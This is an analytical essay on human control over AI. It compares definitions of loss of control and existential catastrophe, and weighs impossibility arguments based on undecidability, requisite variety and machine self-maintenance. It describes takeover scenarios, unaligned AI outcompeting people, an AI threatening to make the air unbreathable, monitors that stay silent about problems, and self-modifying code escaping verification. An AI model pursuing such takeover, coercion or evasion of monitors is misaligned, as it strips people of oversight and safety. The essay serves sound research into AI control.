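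An AI could be prepotent without surpassing people at everything. Critch and Krueger suggest that it might outdo human science and industry, persuade nations to give up their resources, or copy itself faster than people could intervene, much as a virus can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than it. They also argue that a prepotent AI would probably make the Earth unsurvivable for humans unless people took great care, because humans need particular air, water, food and temperatures, while machines can work under the sea or in space.

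Existential catastrophe is a different kind of concept, because most definitions refer to how good the future would be. Under the definition Greaves prefers, an event is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V if the event happens] > α · (E[V] − E[V if humanity goes extinct]).

V is the value of the future, E[V] is its expected value on the evidence available before the event, and α is a large fraction. Suppose the future has an expected value of 100, which would fall to 0 with extinction and to 8 under a lasting dictatorship. The dictatorship would destroy 92, so it counts as an existential catastrophe even with α at 90%. An event that left 40 would destroy 60, and would count only with a lower α, such as 50%. Greaves considers both values of α reasonable.

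This formula would include a brief period of suffering so enormous that it outweighed much of the future, even if life then returned to normal. Greaves notes that requiring the loss to be permanent would exclude such cases.

Some of these concepts translate easily into conditions on a control measure, and others only in part.

| Concept | Possible condition | What the condition leaves out |
|---|---|---|
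| Loss of control (Bengio and colleagues) | Nobody can direct the AI systems, and any policy that would restore control costs more than a set limit | How people fare |
| Loss of control by degree (Stix and colleagues) | People have few or no ways to interrupt the harm | The severity of the harm |
| Leaving the safety constraints (Barrett and colleagues) | The state moves outside a given set | Who chose the set |
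| Domination (Bales) | AI systems can determine what people do | Whether this power is legitimate |
| Incapacitation (Bales) | Individual power over the goals that make up a good life is below a threshold | Influence over society |
| Disenfranchisement (Bales) | Humanity's joint influence over civilisation is below a threshold | Control over daily life |
| Prepotence (Critch and Krueger) | No joint human policy can stop or reverse the change | The size of the change |
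| Existential catastrophe (Greaves) | None, unless value depends only on control | Everything else of value |

### Catastrophe while people have control

Critch and Krueger describe an AI that leads humanity to extinction. People could prevent this at every point, but never do. If control is measured by what people could do together, humanity has control until it goes extinct.

A failure to coordinate could have this result. Suppose every government can shut down its own AI systems and would do so if the others did, but each fears falling behind, so they all keep them running and disaster follows. Like the three neighbours with the locked front door, the governments could have prevented this together but in practice would not have. Whether this is a catastrophe with control intact therefore depends on which policies we treat as available.

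People could also choose a catastrophe. Without being forced or outmanoeuvred, they might unanimously decide to let machines replace them because they mistakenly believed the machines were conscious and would have wonderful lives. Measures based on how many goals people could attain don't penalise this choice before it is made, and more control would only make it easier to carry out.

### Loss of control without catastrophe

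Suppose an AI takes over, can never be removed, and governs so well that everyone flourishes. Humanity is completely disenfranchised, but on a definition based on value, this need not be an existential catastrophe. Greaves even allows that another intelligent and sentient species could replace humans without a catastrophe. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) accepts that an irreversible loss of control won't always lead to extinction or catastrophe, but predicts that the result will be worse than it could have been, and will stay that way.

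Governing ourselves may be part of what makes the future valuable. If self-government accounts for 30% of that value, the benevolent ruler destroys 30% of it, which is a terrible loss but not an existential catastrophe, whether α is 50% or 90%. For the loss to reach even the lower threshold, self-government would have to account for more than half of the future's value.

A stronger reason for concern is that the ruler may not stay benevolent. If it has a 0.1% chance each year of becoming indifferent to people, the chance that it will have done so reaches 50% after about 700 years, and people will have no way to respond. Bales points out that disenfranchisement removes a safeguard, because today people who care whether humanity survives make many of the decisions.

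But human government is risky too. If it had a 0.2% chance of ending in catastrophe each year, humanity would have only a 25% chance of lasting the same 700 years. With these invented numbers, the ruler is safer. However, people would have to estimate both numbers before handing over power, and couldn't take it back if they were wrong.

Because neither outcome implies the other, the link between them is a matter of probability. If L is a permanent loss of control and C an existential catastrophe, then

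P(C) = P(L) · P(C | L) + P(not L) · P(C | not L).

A policy can reduce the chance of losing control and still make catastrophe more likely. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20%, and the chance of catastrophe is 60% if people lose control and 5% if they keep it. The total risk of catastrophe is 12% + 4% = 16%. Halving the chance of losing control reduces this to 10.5%. But if the only way to do that is to put all AI in the hands of a few people, and under their rule the chance of catastrophe with control kept is 15% instead of 5%, the total rises to 19.5%.

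### Control over others

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, argues that more control is not always better, although writers on AI risk often assume it is. Self-control is usually good, but control over another person is often bad. If a humanoid robot is a person, or represents one, keeping complete control over it may be wrong, but having less control may be unsafe.

One reply is that nobody needs complete control, and that considerable control over others is often acceptable within a role. A parent may make a child do her homework, and an employer may check an employee's work but may not interfere with the employee's religion. On this view, whether controlling a robot is wrong depends on the purpose and limits of the control. This eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it, because people would still have to decide which role such a robot occupies.

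Nyholm's point also applies to control over the environment, which includes other people. Suppose Ana and Bea can each enter any of four rooms, so each has 2 bits of individual power. If Ana could choose Bea's room as well as her own, she could bring about sixteen combinations, so her power would rise to 4 bits and Bea's would fall to 0.

Heitzig and Potham's formula for aggregate power would count this as a loss. Another solution is to leave other people's choices off the list of goals, but that would also exclude some legitimate goals, such as stopping a burglar.

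### Keeping a share of influence

Whether people can keep control for long may depend on how well they compete with AI systems that have other goals. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers a condition under which they would keep up. The condition is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence that people can later use for whatever they turn out to want.

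The name comes from game theory. In symmetric games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If they had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, so both would win, which is impossible.

If Christiano's assumption holds and people begin with 99% of all influence, they should keep roughly that share. Their own AI systems would help them work out the strategies, and Christiano expects these systems to know as much as unaligned ones about which resources will be useful. The assumption therefore requires people to have aligned AI that is about as capable as its rivals. Christiano presents the assumption as a premise for arguing that a particular alignment method would turn out well, and is interested in how the assumption could fail.

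One way people could lose influence to an unaligned AI is by spending resources on the present. Suppose people have 90 units of resources and the AI has 10. If people spend 60 on their current lives while the AI invests everything, they have 30 units for the long run against the AI's 10, so their share falls from 90% to 75%. Christiano sees this as a one-time advantage for the AI, after which people would keep their share stable by copying its strategies. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai replies that even a single loss could destroy much of the future's potential value.

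Christiano adds that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. If they gave away 0.5% of their influence each year and all influence otherwise grew at the same rate, their share would fall from 99% to about 60% in a century. With a threshold of 50%, they would keep control for that century but lose it less than forty years later.

Wei Dai also sees a conflict between obedience and competitiveness. An AI that defers to its user's short-term wishes will go along with her mistakes, which an unaligned AI can exploit. She may also be unable to understand a complex strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replies that she could give broad instructions, such as to make money and ensure that she stays in control of it. That helps if the AI can judge what keeping her in control requires, but she then relies on its judgment in the cases she understands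 least. Wei Dai would like a description of what the user and the AI would do.

Wei Dai notes that even if copying succeeds and people keep their share of influence, they could still fail to get most of what they want, for instance if timing matters. The assumption is also about the share held by a group of humans, so it could be true for the ten owners while everyone else had nothing.

Humans' physical vulnerability is a further obstacle, because some strategies work only for an agent that can survive them. For example, an AI could threaten to make the air unbreathable, but people couldn't make the same threat without endangering themselves.

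## Arguments that lasting human control is impossible

Estimating the chance that people keep control would be pointless if they were certain to lose it. There are three arguments that the loss is nearly certain. They come from the theory of computation, cybernetics and a view of how self-maintaining machines would evolve, and each uses a different definition of control.

### No procedure can judge every program

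Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program D could do this. Someone could then write a program G that takes another program's code as input and uses D to check whether that program would stop when given its own code. G runs forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. When G is given its own code, D's output is wrong either way.

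Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, extend this result to harm. Their argument has four premises:

1. A superintelligent AI can run any program that a computer can run, and at least one of its possible actions harms people.
2. Containing it means preventing it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and letting it act otherwise.
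3. This requires a procedure that decides, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.
4. No such procedure exists.

To prove the fourth premise, we can take any program T and input I and write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then harms people. The new program does harm exactly when T stops on I, so a procedure that could always predict harm would also solve Turing's halting problem.

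Control of an AI system is defined very strictly here, since the overseer must block every harmful program and no harmless one. An overseer could block every harmful program without any computation by blocking everything, so the impossibility comes from also requiring it to allow every harmless program.

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes this work among many other sources and concludes that the best people can hope for is safer AI, not AI that is 100% safe. Yampolskiy studies the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution there would also cover easier cases. But failure in the hardest case wouldn't show that the easier ones can't be solved, and he accepts that people can fully verify a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe.

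The main reply is that nobody needs to judge every program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem but propose building AI from parts that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, if a model's output must lie between 0 and 1, a final step can clip any number outside that range. More generally, a "judge" program could check each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. This works for any model that is sure to finish computing. An agent that calls a model in a loop might never finish, so they would also limit its running time. They acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

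In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) works out what a gatekeeper can still guarantee. The gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, but the list can omit other safe programs. Some operating systems already use a verifier called eBPF, which admits an extension only if it can prove the extension safe.

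Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs and checked whether they ever performed a forbidden operation. About 1.6% did, and among the programs whose behavior could be determined, running each for 128 steps caught every violation. The hard cases are mostly programs written to defeat the gatekeeper, so this result offers little reassurance if a capable AI with other aims writes the programs. But a gatekeeper that requires a proof of safety can reject such programs without determining what they do.

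In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to AIs that rewrite themselves. The central theorem is that, for certain methods of rewriting, no procedure can decide for every system whether the next rewrite would change it from safe to unsafe or the reverse. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, but concedes that this does not show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

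This conclusion is too strong, because the theorem assumes a method of rewriting that would make at least one safe system unsafe. An AI that installed a rewrite only after checking a proof that the rewrite was safe would not be using such a method and could keep changing indefinitely, though it would have to reject safe rewrites that it couldn't prove safe.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that needs supervision. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be far simpler than the system that finds them.

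### Too few responses

By Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator with too few responses cannot hold an outcome steady. Some writers conclude that people cannot keep a world full of AI systems within chosen limits, because people can review and respond to only a small fraction of what those systems do. Control in this argument means regulation, which is closer to the idea of a viability kernel than to the ability to choose among outcomes.

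*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, cites practitioners who find that human review breaks down at the speed and scale of agents' work. Being too slow is a separate problem from having too few responses. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* notes that a regulator will fail, however good its strategy, if it can't receive information and send corrections quickly enough.

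Suppose an AI can take any of 1,024 actions, and its supervisor can either allow an action or stop it. If different actions always led to different outcomes under the same response, at least 512 outcomes would remain possible whatever she did. But if the stop button works, pressing it leads to the same outcome for all 1,024 actions, because the AI's action is not carried out. She can therefore prevent every bad action by always pressing stop, even if she can't tell the actions apart. To get the benefits of the good actions as well, she only needs to tell which actions to allow and which to stop.

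A controller with a coarse goal needs few different responses. For example, people who want the air to stay breathable don't have to control the position of each molecule. However, somebody still has to judge in time which actions to stop, and no person can do that for agents that act thousands of times a minute.

People can use tools to deal with variety. *The CASE Framework* describes a redesign in which machines do this while humans set boundaries and take responsibility for the consequences. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025), which uses a factory-building game to study how to manage complex systems, describes organisations in which each level handles its own disturbances and passes others up or down. If 100 monitoring AIs each watched 100 agents and reported only "fine" or "problem", one person could oversee 10,000 agents by reading 100 short reports.

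Her control then depends on whether she controls the monitors. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do (its effective variety). A monitor that could report a problem but won't adds nothing to her effective variety. Adding monitors may not help much either. Two monitors watching the same agent, each missing 10% of failures, will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they are copies with the same blind spots.

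The variety argument therefore shows that people who oversee many fast systems must depend on other systems, not that control is impossible. Their control is only as good as their ability to direct those other systems and notice when they fail.

### Machines that maintain themselves

The third argument concerns what machines would do to the Earth over centuries. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, developed it, and Remmelt Ellen has presented it to AI safety researchers. Ellen defines the main terms in *Limits to Control* (2025):

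- **Control:** system A controls system B if A can influence B to achieve A's desired subset of states. For a fully autonomous AI, this requires tracking the AI's effects and correcting them.
- **Long term:** forever in theory, and hundreds of years in practice. An earlier version, Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, put the practical horizon at over a thousand years.
- **Safety:** the conditions that the AI's operations cause stay within the range that humans need to survive.
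- **Fully autonomous AI:** any assembly of artificial parts that keeps learning new functions, and maintains and adapts its parts, without needing humans or other organic life.

The definition of control resembles reachability, with a set of states as the target, and the definition of safety resembles the viability kernel. From these definitions, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A fully autonomous AI is a changing population of parts, including hardware and code.
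2. Parts whose effects help them to persist and multiply become more common, whether or not the AI plans this.
3. Those parts do best in conditions that would kill humans. Making computer chips takes extremely high temperatures, for instance, and chips run best at very low ones.
4. No control system can detect and correct enough of the parts' effects to counteract this selection.
5. The AI will therefore eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

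*The convergent dynamic we missed* calls this process "substrate-needs convergence" and contrasts it with instrumental convergence, in which an AI seeks power because power serves goals it represents internally. In substrate-needs convergence, selection acts from outside on all the parts, as it acts on animals that have no plan to evolve, so giving the AI good goals would not be enough.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Plausibly, no control system can track every effect of every part, but Ellen's definition of safety doesn't require this. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking the air molecules. Similarly, a control system might keep temperature, air and water within human limits by measuring them directly and responding when they drift.

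Correction also doesn't have to be perfect to outweigh selection. Suppose one in a million copies of a part is a harmful variant that multiplies 10% faster per generation than the rest. If nothing removes it, it will make up half the population after about 145 generations. But if inspections remove 10% of the variant's copies in each generation, the ratio of its copies to the rest is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 each time, and it slowly dies out. For the fourth premise to hold, inspections would have to miss almost every copy of some harmful variant, even once there were enough copies to change the climate.

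A defender could reply that the inspectors are also made of parts under selection, so variants that weaken inspection would tend to spread. This is a real danger, but whether those variants would prevail depends on rates of copying, error and repair, which the definitions don't specify. Supporters have tried to make the argument more exact. *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability* describes a project with the researcher Anders Sandberg to express part of it in mathematics, and Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop* brought Landry, Sandberg and Yampolskiy together in June 2025 with a similar aim.

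A critic commenting on Ellen's post *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* calls the scenario plausible but not logically necessary, because machines could use the rest of the solar system or live in symbiosis with biological life. Ellen replies that even if some machines left Earth, others would stay, because leaving takes resources they could use to multiply here.

The critic also suggests that designers could give machines lasting restraint, and cites the treatment of cattle in India as an example of a more intelligent species restraining itself for generations. Another commenter points out that a family without enough land to graze a cow can still keep one by letting it feed on other people's land. If this explains the custom, the restraint may have lasted because it benefited the people who practiced it, and machines might not benefit from restraint. Ellen rejects all comparisons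 with human societies because humans are not self-sufficient machinery.

They also disagree about what the argument has to prove. The critic thinks it shows at most that the problem is unsolvable in practice, and Ellen replies that this would justify restricting AI development. It might, but a claim about practice needs evidence about how well particular control systems would work. Arguing that control can't last forever doesn't help to support such a claim, since the brightening Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable with or without AI.

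### What machine-checked proofs change

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection that people could verify particular programs. They dismissed it, arguing that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains. That judgment was about the methods of the time, and proofs have since become much easier to produce.

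In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs, some millions of lines long, in a form that lets a computer check every step. People can rely on such a proof without reading it all, as long as they understand the statement it proves and trust the checker, which is much smaller than the proof. This helps oversight because a checker can reject a faulty proof even if a more capable and dishonest AI wrote it. A gatekeeper could require a proof that each AI-written program obeys certain rules. If proofs were easier to produce, it would turn away fewer safe programs for lack of a proof.

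An example from Pérez-Acle uses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a machine tests these numbers one at a time and seals the woman's four doors if any number fails. The machine is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so a gatekeeper can't certify it without a proof of the conjecture. A proof would show that the machine is safe, which no number of successful tests could do. The undecidability theorem would still hold, because for any given method there are other safe programs it can't certify.

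But someone still has to state the right property. Mathematicians can agree on exactly what a conjecture says before anyone proves it, but there is no such agreement about "humans keep control". Even a simple rule can have gaps. Suppose a proof shows that a machine opens the requested door whenever it registers a button press. A machine that never registers a press satisfies this rule. If an AI writes the rule as well as the proof, people have to look for such gaps themselves.

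The model used in a proof also has to match the world. A proof that a program never sends the "seal" command doesn't rule out a jammed lock, a power cut or a second machine that welds the doors shut. Pérez-Acle raises the same reservation about the gatekeeper theorems, in which the forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm". Proving that an AI never calls a particular function may become routine, but proving that it never manipulates anyone would require a mathematical definition of manipulation and an accurate model of the people it talks to.

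A proof about one program also doesn't cover whatever replaces it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs Yampolskiy's case from a podcast interview, includes the premise that a self-modifying system can always store parts of its code outside itself, where guarantees no longer apply. A rule against running any code without a proof would help if the hardware enforced it. Yampolskiy also quotes an argument that someone could copy a verified AI, remove its safety features and distribute the result. A guarantee covering every AI in the world would therefore have to cover the people who build and run them, and no proof checker can make those people use the verified version.
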